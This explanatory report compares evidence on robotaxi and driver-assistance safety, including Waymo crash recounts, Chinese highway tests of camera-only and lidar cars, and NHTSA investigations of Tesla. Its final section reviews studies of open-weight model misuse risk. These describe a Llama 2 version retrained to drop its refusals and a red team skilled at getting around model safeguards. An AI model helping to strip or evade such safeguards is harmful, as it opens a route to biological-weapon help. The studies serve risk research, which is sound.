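Cummings was already a target in the sensor dispute. In October 2021 the Biden administration chose her as a senior safety adviser at NHTSA. She had written in 2019 that Tesla's Autopilot "easily causes mode confusion, is unreliable and unsafe", according to Fox Business' *Buttigieg invites Elon Musk to chat*. She also sat on the board of Veoneer, a Swedish supplier whose products included lidar. Musk tweeted that her record was "extremely biased against Tesla", and she replied that she would be happy to talk with him. A petition by Tesla supporters asking the government to review the appointment had almost 24,000 signatures within days, according to RedOrbit's *Biden Appointment of Possible Autonomous Driving Software Regulator Sparks Backlash*.

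NHTSA ordered Cummings to stay out of any matter relating to Tesla, which the Transportation Department later confirmed, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA Safety Advisor Dr. Mary “Missy” Cummings ordered to recuse herself*. She also said she would leave Veoneer's board. These were reasonable remedies for a regulator with a commercial tie to one side, but they have no bearing on whether her later analysis was right. That analysis also does not fit the accusation well, because the three companies she studied, Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, all use lidar, and she rated all of them worse than average drivers. Readers can find the fault in her comparison by checking the numbers, without a theory about her motives.

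### A checklist for comparing crash rates

Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist* (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), made 15 recommendations for studies that compare automated vehicles with human drivers. The group included staff of Waymo, Cruise, the insurer Swiss Re, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and several universities.

The first recommendation is to compare crashes of the same kind, measured in the same unit, on similar roads. Cummings's comparison does not do this, and neither did the early estimates for Tesla's Austin robotaxis. Other recommendations are to state the uncertainty, describe the service and its dates, document every step so that others can repeat it, and avoid assuming that a good record in minor crashes will carry over to severe ones.

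When no choice is clearly right, the checklist advises researchers to pick the one that makes the automated vehicle look worse. Waymo's study did this by counting a crash as police-reported even if the federal file listed police involvement as unknown. Waymo helped write the checklist, which others use to judge the company. That is a reason to read it carefully, but this rule works against Waymo's interest. The checklist still leaves researchers a lot of discretion. For example, they can fix a mismatch in reporting by removing minor crashes from the automated side or by adding estimated ones to the human side, and the two methods will give different results.

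### The Insurance Institute's recount

IIHS, an insurer-funded research body, took the first approach. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with every Level 4 crash report filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Records in the federal files | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and a usable description | 736 |
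| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of those, crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver on board | 64 |

Many duplicates arose because two companies, such as Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had to report the same crash. The next step removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, and two more with inadequate descriptions.

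The three authors then read the descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous company name. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They counted the maybes as reportable, which brought the reportable share to 22% and made the automated cars look worse.

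Waymo had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Both rates exclude motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

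### How wrong the judges could have been

The paper doesn't describe hiding company names from the judges, so an author who admired Waymo could have been lenient with its reports. The judges found 18% of Waymo's crashes reportable or possibly reportable, close to Zoox's 19% and the smaller companies' 18.5%. Cruise's share was much higher, at 35%, which could mean that its crashes were worse or that the judges were harder on it. These rates give no sign that the judges were especially lenient with Waymo.

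The judges would also have had to be extremely lenient to produce this result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes in 50 million miles. The judges dismissed 308 of its driverless crashes as too minor, and they would have had to be wrong about 139 of those (45%) for Waymo's total to match the human rate.

The federal files allow a rough check because they often show whether the police were involved. The police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the judges considered unreportable. If that share also holds for Waymo's driverless crashes, adding all the police-involved ones back raises Waymo's total to about 113, and its rate is still 44% below the human rate.

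The recount is not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage. Lin and colleagues write that the company operating a system has the best data for evaluating it but also a stake in the result. Two of the three IIHS authors had also worked on the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff. But Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to create a 68% difference, which would be a large legal risk.

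In San Francisco, the result depends heavily on the area used for the human baseline. Waymo drove mainly within the city, but the IIHS baseline also covered Oakland and other surrounding places, where the combined human rate was 2.40 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 1.56 is 35% lower than that. It would be about 73% lower than the 5.86 that Kusano and colleagues used for San Francisco County alone. The 73% is only approximate because the years and methods differ, but the 35% probably understates Waymo's advantage in the city.

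Other differences may favour Waymo. Nearly half of its crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo drives more on slow streets, but there is no mileage by speed limit for either group to confirm it. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, though a study of insurance claims suggests that this matters little. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers overall and 86% fewer than people driving recent cars (summarised in Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*).

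Some readers accepted the recount but objected to using the average human driver as the standard, including Streetsblog NYC in *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). Goodall (2021) had already pointed out that the average crash rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that only matches it is less safe than a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues also warn that beating the human rate does not make a service "safe". How much safer than human drivers a robotaxi should have to be is partly a question of values.

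### Why Waymo's cars are so often hit from behind

In nearly half of the crashes Cummings studied, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, about twice the usual share for human drivers. She attributed many of these collisions to phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for something that isn't there.

The IIHS figures show a similar pattern. Being hit from behind in a two-vehicle crash accounted for 20% of Waymo's reportable crashes and 11% of human drivers'. Per mile, however, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, though the numbers are too small to rule out an equal rate. These crashes made up a larger share of Waymo's total because the gap between Waymo and human drivers was even wider for other crashes. Injury crashes follow the same pattern on Waymo's safety page, which in March 2026 reported 44% fewer front-to-rear collisions than expected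 and 96% fewer collisions at intersections. Phantom braking may still be a real fault, because cars that braked more predictably might be hit even less often.

### What crash reports show without mileage

Most of Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage. To include every company that files reports, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) therefore compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Its main analysis compared 828 self-driving crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles.

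Under every definition Jang tried, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the driverless share was less than half the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share. These results cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall, because they compare the mix of crashes rather than the crash rate.

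Rear-end crashes allow a stronger inference, because how often a car is hit from behind depends largely on how much it is on the road, which makes those crashes a rough substitute for mileage. Among human drivers, vehicles rear-end others as often as they are rear-ended. The automated cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended. Without Waymo the ratio was similar, about one in seven, but there were too few data for much confidence. If automated cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, this method overstates their safety.

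Jang also found two misleading features in the federal data. One is the record of tows. Towing usually suggests serious damage, but a robotaxi company may tow a car after a light knock to a sensor. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Counting every crash with a tow as severe made severe reversing crashes look ten times as common among automated cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe reversing crashes remained.

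About half of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside, which lowers the injury figures because fewer people were there to be hurt. Jang estimated that this explained 42% of the difference between automated and human crashes in how often someone was injured. IIHS found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but the reduction would have been roughly 74% if Waymo's empty cars had produced injuries as often as its occupied ones. Fewer injuries are a real benefit, but the part of the reduction due to empty cars doesn't come from better driving.

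### The AI reader and the companies' wording

Jang used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the crash descriptions and determine which vehicle struck the other, instructing it to consider only the point of contact and ignore fault. Separate contact data in the federal files showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. The companies write the descriptions, and Jang concluded that the model's classifications had shifted towards their framing. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end analysis.

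The model also judged whether each crash was reportable to the police. To test its consistency, Jang altered 50 descriptions in ways that should or should not have changed the answer. When only the company's name changed, the model's answer changed in 14% of cases, although its instructions were not to treat the company's identity as evidence.

That is a serious flaw in a judge, but it does not show that the model favoured a particular company. The model seems to have been generally unstable, since other irrelevant edits, such as adding a standard sentence about the federal filing, changed the label about as often. Jang also does not report which companies gained or lost from the switches. The prompt gave the model the company's name separately from the description, which a later study could easily avoid.

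The descriptions can mislead human readers too. The federal record named a police agency in 512 crashes, but the model labelled 47% of these unreportable, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. The IIHS researchers read descriptions from the same files, so they may also have missed some reportable crashes. No one has tested whether changing the company's name would have changed the researchers' answers.

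### The child struck near a school

Waymo's average crash rate was low, but people still argued about one crash in January 2026. A driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board and NHTSA both opened investigations.

Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe the company's reference driver in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* as unimpaired, with eyes on the conflict, and fitted to data from real human driving. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes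 tired or looking at a phone.

But such a model estimates how a person would respond once an emergency has begun, assuming they were driving at the same speed as the car. Critics argued that a careful person would already have been driving more slowly past a school with children and double-parked cars nearby. NHTSA also investigated whether the car had been cautious enough for the place and time.

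The starting speed can determine whether a driver hits the child. Suppose a driver takes 0.8 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared. If that driver hits the child at 14 mph after approaching at 17 mph, the child must have appeared about 7.4 metres ahead. The same driver approaching at 12 mph would have stopped about a metre short of the child.

Waymo's car may therefore have reacted better than a person would have and still been going too fast for the street. The disagreement is over whether to compare it with a person driving at the same speed when the emergency began or with one who had chosen a speed suited to a school at drop-off. Investigators could help resolve this by measuring how fast attentive drivers pass that school at the same hour.

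Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* includes a struck child among the incidents that become symbols of dangerous robots, and argues that they distract from the much greater harm done by human drivers. Waymo's figures support the wider point. Its page listed five pedestrian-injury crashes where human drivers would have been expected to have 66. But these figures combine all streets and hours, so they cannot show whether the cars slow down enough around schools.

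### Why the record does not isolate lidar

Waymo's crash record is good evidence for a claim about the system as a whole. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale." Waymo claims 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over more than 220 million driverless miles, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*.

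Waymo's crash record is much weaker evidence for the design claim that lidar makes cars safer. The human drivers it is compared with have no lidar, but they also drink, speed, tire and look at their phones. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Constant attention and obedience to speed limits could produce much of that improvement, and a camera-only system could do both. Waymo also maps its streets in advance and, during the period IIHS studied, stayed off motorways and out of severe weather.

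Cars with lidar can evidently have very different crash rates. In Cummings's figures, Cruise and Zoox, which also used lidar, crashed three to four times as often per mile as Waymo, though the exact ratios are unreliable because her rates are crude and the two smaller companies had driven little. Lidar also did not stop a Cruise car in San Francisco from dragging a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023, after a human driver had knocked her into its path. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts that the car rolled to the kerb with the woman pinned underneath instead of staying where it was.

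Scanlon and colleagues cite a study that isolated the effect of crash-avoidance equipment. Among otherwise identical cars, those with a forward-collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and those that also had automatic braking did so 50% less often. Waymo's public crash record contains no such comparison for lidar, because every car in its driverless fleet has lidar.

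## Tests and investigations that try to isolate the sensors

Crash records can't isolate the effect of a car's sensors, so people have looked for evidence in staged tests, defect investigations and experiments on driving software. In the best-known staged test, held in China in July 2025, Tesla's camera-only cars came first.

### Thirty-six cars on a closed highway

Dongchedi, a car website backed by TikTok's owner ByteDance, ran the test with the state broadcaster CCTV. They closed a real highway and tested the Level 2 systems of 36 cars. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* describes the six hazards:

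- the car ahead swerves away and reveals a stopped car
- roadworks close the lane at short notice
- at night, roadworks force a merge beside a truck that is partly in the way
- at night, an unlit car stands across two lanes
- a vehicle joining the highway cuts across in front
- a dummy boar runs across the road

The 216 crashes in Dongchedi's title are 36 cars multiplied by six hazards. The actual number of runs was lower because some cars were too damaged to continue, and Dongchedi used only the best car of each brand for some of the harder hazards. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) gives the totals as 183 runs and 44 passes, or 24%.

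Published counts for individual cars conflict. The most complete list comes from TeslaMagz, a Tesla fan magazine, but it contradicts the magazine's hazard-by-hazard table. The list is still usable because it is consistent with ChinaEVHome's totals, and InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China's Toughest Test Yet* gives the same counts for the top six cars.

| Hazards passed | Cars |
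|---|---|
| 5 | Tesla Model 3, Tesla Model X |
| 3 | Xpeng G6, Aito M9, Luxeed R7, Denza Z9GT |
| 2 | Aion RT, Toyota bZ3X, Avatr 12, Avatr 07, Aito M7 |
| 1 | Li L6, Xiaomi SU7, Xiaomi SU7 Ultra, Aito M8, BYD Qin L, BYD Seagull, iCar V23, Nio ES6 |
| 0 | Zeekr 001, Zeekr 7X, Xpeng P7+, BYD Han L, BYD Song Pro, Leapmotor C10, Volkswagen Passat, Honda P7, Onvo L60, Firefly, Exeed ET, and one model each from Baojun and Lynk & Co |

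The cars with three or more passes faced all six hazards, but many of the others faced only four or five. The list omits four cars, which must account for the remaining four passes. In *Real-World ADAS Tests On Chinese Highways And Urban Roads*, Keran (2025) ranks one of them, the Wey Lanshan, third and says another, the Mercedes C-Class, passed none of the tests.

The two Teslas passed 10 of their 12 runs, and all the other cars together passed 34 of 171, or 20%. Luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. But each car attempted each hazard only once, and a car that passes five out of six, as each Tesla did, could have a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. The Model X drove into the roadworks, which the Model 3 handled, and the Model 3 hit the boar, which only the Model X avoided.

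### Objections to the test

Critics said that speeds and following distances differed between cars. This could matter a great deal, since at 120 km/h each extra 10 metres gives a car 0.3 seconds more to react. The difference is a fair part of the result if the driving systems chose their own distances, but not if the testers chose them. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports further allegations that people had interfered with some runs or that a sensor had been blocked. Dongchedi maintained that it had tested every car under standard conditions.

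None of the runs took place in heavy rain or fog, which is the most important gap for the sensor dispute. Two of the hazards were at night, when lidar should help, and both Teslas passed both tests. The Leapmotor C10 had lidar and still drove into the back of the truck.

In China the result also became a question of national loyalty. According to The East is Read's *Don't Fear Tesla's Lead*, some internet users accused Dongchedi of favouring foreign brands, and the commentator Hu Xijin warned against a nationalist overreaction. On the day the video came out, CCTV edited its post about it to remove its own name as a partner. Dongchedi replied that it had meant to teach the public the limits of driver assistance, and that the results applied only to the situations tested.

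Musk reposted the results and said Tesla had come top despite having no local training data. He added that more training data from simulation and test tracks would raise its score to six out of six. Both comments are about software. TeslaMagz announced that "Vision-Only Outperformed Lidar", but it also concluded that software was the main difference between the cars.

### The second test, on city streets

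Dongchedi then put 26 of the cars through nine situations on closed city roads, including children running out and a scooter changing lanes. They passed 103 of 233 runs, or 44%. The Model X again came first, with eight passes out of nine. The Model 3 passed only five, fewer than several Chinese-market cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*, Avatr and Aito did about as well as Tesla when results were averaged by brand. All the runs were in daylight and good weather.

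TeslaMagz reported that Dongchedi planned another test, at night and in rain, for late 2025, but it is unclear whether it took place. Other testing has involved more repetition. GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025) reports that the China Automotive Engineering Research Institute carried out thousands of runs with more than 40 models, in situations that included disappearing lead cars and crossing animals. More runs reduce the effect of luck, but they don't solve the problem of comparing different companies' cars.

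### Why comparing brands cannot isolate a sensor

A comparison between car brands measures the combined effect of their sensors, software, training data, brakes and driving style. Suppose a camera-only car with weak software passes 30% of hazard tests, good software adds 40 percentage points, and lidar adds 10. A camera-only car with good software would then pass 70%, and a lidar car with weak software would pass 40%. The camera-only car would win by 30 points, even though adding lidar would raise its score to 80%.

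Several of the Chinese results suggest that software mattered a great deal. The Wey Lanshan placed third on the highway but was among the worst in the city, with the same sensors. The Toyota bZ3X did better in the city, where it passed seven of nine hazards, than on the highway, where it passed two of six. Cars from different brands that used Huawei's driving system tended to behave alike. Other camera-only cars did worse than Tesla's, so the lack of lidar cannot explain why the Teslas did well.

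Xpeng's results could support the opposite conclusion. Its G6, which has lidar, passed three of six highway hazards, while its P7+, which does not, passed none of four. But this comparison is also unreliable, because the two models differ in more than lidar and neither attempted any hazard more than once.

The Volvo EX90 and the related Polestar 3 are a closer match. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating body, tested the EX90 with lidar and the Polestar 3 without it, and their results were very similar. Euro NCAP said lidar played no part in the EX90's performance in its tests. The comparison therefore shows that a car can earn five stars without lidar, but not what lidar adds when a car uses it.

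### The painted wall

Four months before the Chinese test, the American YouTuber Mark Rober compared a Tesla Model Y with a car that used lidar. The Tesla hit a child-sized dummy in artificial fog and again in heavy spray, and it drove through a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. The lidar car stopped each time. *Elon Musk* (2025), on DSHR's Blog, said the video demonstrated why self-driving cars need lidar. The video had 16 million views by then.

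Tesla's supporters objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of the newer FSD. Some also accused him of switching Autopilot off before the wall, because one shot showed it disengaged. Rober then released longer footage in which Autopilot was on during the approach and disengaged a fraction of a second before impact. This answers the accusation of fakery but not the objection that he should have used FSD. Critics also pointed out that Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, had supplied the other car. Luminar's commercial interest was a good reason for someone else to repeat the test.

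Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, tested FSD against a painted wall within days. A Model Y with Tesla's older cameras and computer did not stop for the wall, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware and software did. The Cybertruck has no lidar, so its success shows that a camera-only car can detect such a wall. It doesn't show that lidar is unnecessary, since lidar measures the distance to a wall directly, whatever is painted on it. The two Teslas had different cameras, computers and software, so the test also doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

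Drivers rarely encounter painted walls, so Rober's fog and spray tests were more relevant to road safety. But those tests compared two companies' cars rather than just their sensors, and Tesla's newer software might have done better.

### The federal investigation of glare, fog and dust

NHTSA has been investigating real crashes in poor visibility since October 2024, when it knew of four involving FSD. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the possible defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to such conditions. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the alleged defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect that poor visibility has degraded the system and to warn the driver appropriately.

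The case rests on nine crashes, including one death, and NHTSA was reviewing six more incidents that might be related. In the crashes it examined, FSD gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all. NHTSA also found that in some crashes FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A crash rate can't be calculated without knowing how many miles were driven in such conditions. The count may also be too low, since Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify such crashes consistently because of limits in its data.

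Tesla began developing an update to its visibility-detection software on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which doesn't establish that it would have prevented them. In March NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla had also said publicly that a method it calls direct photon counting, which uses the camera's raw light readings, eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA noted this claim without endorsing it.

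Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* called the central finding "damning for Tesla's camera-only approach". NHTSA has raised concerns but has not yet concluded that a defect exists, and the alleged failure is different from the absence of lidar. If low sun blinds a camera-only car, but its software notices at once and gives the driver several seconds to take over, the car doesn't have the alleged defect. A car with lidar could have the defect if its software failed to notice that glare had hidden a traffic light, because lidar cannot read the light's colour. Tesla might be able to fix its cars with earlier warnings alone.

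Radar might have detected some of the vehicles that the cameras missed in the crashes investigated, because glare doesn't affect it and fog and dust hardly do. A second kind of sensor is more valuable in a driverless car, which can't rely on warning a driver and has to see well enough to continue or stop safely. But none of the nine cars can be compared with one that had radar or lidar switched on in the same conditions, so the investigation can't establish how many of the crashes either sensor would have prevented.

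The latest public step in the case is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, 2026, with answers due by August 12. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage under each driving mode, which would supply some of the missing exposure data. It also asked how far the sensors can detect objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and requested any comparisons Tesla made before and after it moved to cameras alone in 2021. One request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone is poor evidence of what Tesla's engineers had found.

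NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and what it had given up to reduce false alarms. Every sensor design involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed problems. A detector that reacts to every patch of glare will annoy drivers and may teach them to ignore it, but one that waits for stronger evidence will miss more real problems.

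NHTSA typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek, and then either closes the case or presses for a recall. A recall would establish a problem only with FSD as Tesla built it, and closing the case would not prove that cameras are enough.

### What happened when Tesla removed radar

Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 is the closest thing to a real-world test of removing a sensor, though it involved radar rather than lidar. Drivers of the affected models soon began reporting phantom braking, in which the car brakes for no apparent reason, typically losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed. NHTSA had received 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by mid-February 2022, when it opened an investigation of 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA and Tesla eventually had reports concerning about 25,900 of those cars, or 3.7%, but no reports of collisions.

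NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026, without requiring Tesla to act. In *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), it wrote that some of Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Many drivers described sunny roads with shadows, which suggests that the camera system may have mistaken shadows for obstacles. False braking continued after Tesla removed radar, although Musk had argued that the removal would stop the two sensors from contradicting each other.

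The timing does not prove that the missing radar caused the complaints. A recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation prompted people to report. Tesla released software updates that targeted the problem in February and March 2022, and reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. These cars did not get their radar back, so much of the problem may have come from camera software that Tesla released too early, though some owners may have just stopped reporting it.

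### The same system with one sensor changed

A better experiment would use identical cars that carry both cameras and lidar. Engineers would build two versions of the driving software, one using cameras alone and one using both, and put equal effort and training data into each. They would then randomly assign the versions to cars driving the same roads at the same hours and in the same weather.

Switching lidar off would put the camera-only design at an unfair disadvantage, because software that has learned to rely on lidar will do badly without it. Adding lidar at the last minute to software built for cameras would be unfair to the lidar design. A company deciding what to build might also want to test a third version, with the money for lidar spent on better cameras or more computing power instead.

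If one version truly passes 80% of hazards and the other 90%, such a test needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. Researchers should also report results for night, glare, fog and dust separately, because a large benefit in fog can be too small to notice in an average over mostly clear days.

*WZPlanner* (2026) reports a small comparison of one driving model with and without lidar. The researchers adjusted the model on three real-world scenarios and tested it on a fourth. They scored it from 0 to 1 using F1, which penalises both missed features and false detections.

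| What the model had to identify or predict | Cameras only | Cameras and lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes | 0.895 | 0.882 |
| Work zones | 0.509 | 0.549 |
| The car's path | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Overall | 0.840 | 0.844 |

Lidar made almost no difference overall. It helped with work zones, where both versions were weakest, while the camera-only version was slightly better at lanes. This pattern is plausible because barriers and cones stand up from the road, whereas lane markings are flat paint. But differences of a few hundredths in a single test scenario are not reliable, and the scores measure what the model recognised and planned. They do not directly measure whether a car would crash.

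Other engineering papers report strong results without lidar but don't isolate lidar's effect. *PRIX* (2025), for example, presents a camera-only driving model that rivals leading systems that use several kinds of sensor. The models differ in design as well as in sensors, so the result shows how good a camera-only system can be, but not whether adding lidar would improve it.

Tesla could provide stronger evidence about radar from data it may already have. Around May 2021 it built otherwise similar Model 3s with and without radar, and for a time the cars with radar still used it. Comparing the two groups' crashes per mile, by road type and weather, would come much closer to isolating radar's effect than comparing a Tesla with a Waymo. The software also changed with the hardware, so Tesla would need to publish which version each car was running.

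## Studies of whether open-weight models add to the risk of misuse

The results of tests for dangerous AI models, like those of car sensor tests, depend on what the system is compared with. If an attacker could get the same help from a search engine, publishing a model's weights adds little danger. Researchers have debated this mostly in relation to biological weapons, and much of their disagreement comes from using different baselines.

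### The 2023 exercise with an altered model

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, recruited 17 people around Boston, from novices to graduate students in biology. The participants pretended to be terrorists trying to obtain a historical pandemic virus. They put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, then the largest open-weight language model. Meta had trained one version to refuse such requests. Outside developers had retrained the other to answer anything for about $200, whereas training the original had cost millions. Participants could also search the web.

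Meta's version almost always refused to help, while the altered version almost always tried. No participant assembled a complete plan in the one to three hours available, though one came close. All but one found the altered version much more helpful. The researchers concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would enable more people to obtain pandemic viruses, however carefully the developer had safeguarded the models.

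The exercise is good evidence that a model's refusals don't survive the release of its weights, but poor evidence of how much the altered model would help an attacker, because no group did the task with only the internet. An attacker who got a refusal from Meta's version would look elsewhere, so that version is the wrong baseline for measuring added danger. Gopal and colleagues replied that they had never claimed models offer information people can't find otherwise, only that models make it much quicker to understand. That is plausible, but measuring the time saved would have required an internet-only group.

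### A critique of the citations

The best-known attack on this research is *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn. A number of AI researchers shared it, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. The post examines the citations on biology in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that argued some future models would be too dangerous to publish.

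1a3orn set two conditions for good evidence. The model must supply information that people cannot easily get from textbooks, the web or other sources. The lack of that information must also be a serious obstacle to making a weapon. The main obstacle to making an atomic bomb, for example, is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

None of the cited works met both conditions. Anthropic had said that models without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone, though the effect was probably small at the time. It had not published the data. An overview of the risks left open whether models teach better than search engines. The one experiment had students question chatbots about pandemics, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet. Several other policy papers cited the same experiment, which made the evidence look broader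 than it was.

In the discussion below the post, a co-author of the policy paper called the criticism of its biology sources valid. A researcher behind the Llama exercise agreed that a comparison group using a search engine would have made it more rigorous, and that it did not show that current open models greatly increase the risk. But the researcher maintained that future models would, and asked whether sceptics would bet on language models having almost no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years. A model that speeds up legitimate biology will probably speed up some illegitimate biology too. 1a3orn replied that most useful laboratory questions sound innocent, so closed models would answer them as well.

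Other commenters pointed out that the policy paper explicitly did not say existing models were too risky. 1a3orn agreed that the post should have distinguished more carefully between current and future models, but noted that the paper made claims about the distant future while recommending policies for the present. Current and future models are confused throughout the dispute. CSET observes that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening more capable ones.

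The post also suggested that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded many of the researchers involved, may have funded research to provide citations for a ban it already wanted. Commenters replied that the foundation's grantees usually choose their own topics. The foundation had also funded the institute behind a paper that 1a3orn cited on the other side. The missing control group would be just as serious a flaw regardless of who funded the study. Commenters also replied that biosecurity researchers withhold some evidence because publishing it could help attackers. That may be true, but outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they aren't allowed to see.

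### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns the baseline objection into a general method for assessing marginal risk, the harm that a release adds. The method has six steps, and the paper applies it to seven earlier studies, including the Llama exercise.

| Step | What the researcher must establish | The Llama exercise |
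|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Clear: untrained people obtaining a pandemic virus |
| 2. Existing risk | How likely the harm is without open models | Missing |
| 3. Existing defences | What already prevents it, and how well | Partial: covers immunity and scarce expertise, but not controls on materials |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to the danger | Missing: no comparison with the internet or with closed models whose safeguards users have evaded |
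| 5. Ease of defence | Whether society could counter the new danger | Missing: proposes legal liability and insurance, with no evidence that they would work |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the conclusion depends on | Missing |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues stress that these studies' conclusions are not necessarily wrong, but are insufficient on their own to show added risk. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the paper's method does not always favour openness. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, as of early 2024, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people, where open models had already caused clear harm that was hard to prevent.

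Researchers using this method still have to choose a baseline. They can compare an open model with the internet, a closed model or the best open model already available, and may get three different answers. The method also doesn't cover the benefits of a release, so its results alone are not enough to decide whether a developer should publish the model.

### The RAND and OpenAI experiments

Two experiments published in January 2024 included the internet-only groups that had been missing. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), of the research organisation RAND, had teams of three plan an imaginary attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Experts in biology and security scored the plans for feasibility. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals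 on five written tasks in sessions of up to five hours. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

| Participants | Internet only | Internet and a model | Average change with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: 12 main teams | 4 teams | 8 teams | −0.22 on a 9-point scale |
| OpenAI: 50 biologists with doctorates | 25 people | 25 people | +0.88 on a 10-point accuracy scale |
| OpenAI: 50 students | 25 people | 25 people | +0.25 on the same scale |

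None of these differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. No RAND team, with or without a model, produced a plan that the judges considered satisfactory. RAND also ran three extra teams, and one of them, made up of people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, scored highest of all. But that team relied mainly on scientific papers, and fewer experts judged its plan.

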